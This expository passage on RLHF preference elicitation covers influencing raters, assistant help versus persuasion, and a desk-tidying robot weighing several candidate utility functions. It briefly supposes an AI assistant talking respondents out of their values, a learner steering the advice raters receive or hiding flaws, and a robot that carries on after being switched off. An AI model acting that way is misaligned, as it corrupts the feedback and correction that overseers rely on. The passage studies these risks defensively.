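Designers can try to get people to answer preference questions the way the model assumes they do, rather than changing the model to match people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments with clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers wanted people to judge clips either by summed reward or by regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones.

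They tried three approaches: showing the relevant score beside each clip, training people to calculate it, and changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table compares each group with people who received no such help.

| Approach | Aim | Did answers fit the model better? | Did the learner do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
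| Display the score | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train on the same task | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train on a different task | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and the researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs. In the third row, people gave the answers the model assumed, but this didn't help because answers based on summed reward can leave the reward function unidentifiable. Training on a different task also seems to have tired people who had to learn to calculate regret. Without any training, people's answers already fitted the regret model better than the trained group's answers fitted the summed-reward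 model.

The researchers had taught every participant the reward function, so they knew which values the answers should express. In ordinary use, nobody can check answers this way. A person trained to consider only immediate outcomes may answer consistently while leaving out later consequences they care about. The researchers suggest asking people to judge both outcomes and decisions. For example, people can judge that winning a lottery is better than losing, and also that buying the ticket was a mistake.

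### When help improves an answer and when it replaces the preference

Respondents may also need more time, an expert's advice or an AI assistant that summarises the options and points out flaws. Whether these help depends on why their unaided answers were wrong.

More time helps people who rushed or overlooked something. It did little for the gamblers who still reversed their preferences after repeated rounds and careful instructions. Many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment revised their answers on reflection, but revised answers aren't necessarily closer to people's values.

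An expert or an assistant can give respondents the facts they are missing, which avoids the need to model their false beliefs. In the earlier example, a respondent preferred a cliff path to a detour because they thought the agent would never fall. If an expert tells them that it falls 10 per cent of the time, they should switch to the detour, even though their values haven't changed.

Suppose the respondent already knows the risk and prefers the detour, and an assistant persuades them to rate a fall at −5 instead of −50. This raises the average value of the cliff path from 4 to 8.5, above the detour's 6, so they switch to it. This is an improvement if the assistant corrected a false belief about the damage a fall causes. But if the respondent understood the damage and the assistant talked them out of caring about it, the learner receives the assistant's preference. The learner can't distinguish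 these cases from the answer alone, because it is the same in both.

A designer can reduce this risk by limiting the assistant's help to claims that someone can check and leaving the respondent to weigh the consequences. The designer can also record the answers before and after the help, along with the reason for any change, and ask again later without the assistant. If people still remember the facts but return to their first answer, persuasion is a likely explanation for the earlier change. Even then, deciding which answer to trust requires a normative assumption, because people sometimes change their values for reasons they endorse.

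If an AI assistant that helps people answer the questions was trained on the same approval ratings as the learner, it may overlook the flaws that the learner has learned to hide. If the learner itself chooses the advice people receive, it can influence their answers. The counterfactual remedy, which defines the learner's goal by what people would have said under a fixed procedure, removes the incentive to do so only if the designer can specify in advance what help is acceptable.

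### Acting on several candidate utility functions

Even with better questions and better readings of the answers, a learner will usually still have several plausible utility functions. It can keep them all and let the differences between them affect what it does. Suppose a household robot is tidying a desk covered in loose papers and has two candidates for what its owner wants.

| Action | Owner wants a clear desk | Owner wants the papers kept |
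|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers away | 10 | −40 |
| File them | 7 | 5 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do what the owner wants | 9 | 4 |

If the first candidate has a probability of 90 per cent, the expected value is 5 for throwing the papers away, 6.8 for filing them and 8.5 for asking, so the robot should ask. The value for asking assumes a reliable answer. If the owner misunderstands the question 20 per cent of the time, asking is worth about 7.1, only slightly more than filing.

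When the robot is 99 per cent sure that the owner just wants a clear desk, throwing the papers away is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 8.95, so a robot that maximises expected utility stops asking. A more cautious robot could refuse any action that would be worse than leaving the papers alone under either hypothesis about what the owner wants. It would still ask or file the papers, which would be somewhat less convenient for the owner in the 99 cases out of 100 where they just want a clear desk.

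These calculations also require a common scale for the candidates, which choices alone don't provide. Tripling every number in the last column wouldn't change what an owner with those values prefers, but at 99 per cent it would make asking better than throwing the papers away.

### When every candidate is wrong in the same way

If the robot is cautious only when its candidate estimates of the owner's values disagree, an error they all share won't make it cautious. Suppose the owner glanced at the top sheet and told the robot that the papers were old drafts, but the pile also contains the only signed copy of a contract. The robot has three equally likely candidates, which value throwing the papers away at 10, 8 and 6. Throwing them away is the best action under all three, so the robot has no reason to ask or hold back, even though the true value is −40.

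Even switching the robot off may not help, because it can't use any evidence to learn a possibility that isn't on its list. With b = 1 and stopping worth 0, the interruption is most likely under the third candidate, whose probability rises to 87 per cent. But throwing the papers away is still the better choice under that candidate, so the robot will carry on if someone switches it back on.

Neural networks can have the same weakness. Reddy and colleagues measure doubt by how much several networks disagree, but they train each network on all the labels and vary only its random starting point. If the labels contain a systematic error, all the networks can learn it. They note that doubt is hard to estimate in neural networks, especially early in training. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a reward model limited to weighted sums of features stopped improving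 before its errors fell to 10 per cent, while a more flexible model continued to improve. Candidates that share such a limit may agree because none can represent the right answer.

More data can make the problem worse, because a learner that has become almost certain of a wrong ranking stops asking and acts on it.

The learner can remain uncertain by considering several response models as well as several utility functions. In the example of the short and long replies, suppose it assigns equal probability to a length bonus of 0 and a bonus of 1, and has no initial reason to favour either reply. If 37.8 per cent of people choose the short reply, its utility is 0.5 lower than the long reply's under the first response model and 0.5 higher under the second. More answers to the same question won't show which model is right. A learner that takes this into account can avoid relying on length and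 instead ask people to choose between a reply and a padded copy of it. The two models predict that 50 and 73 per cent of people, respectively, will choose the padded copy.

A designer can't keep adding possible explanations of people's answers to the list indefinitely. If the list includes all of them, every action, including doing nothing, will be wrong under at least one. Waiting isn't always safe, since a robot that reminds someone to take their medicine can do harm by staying silent.
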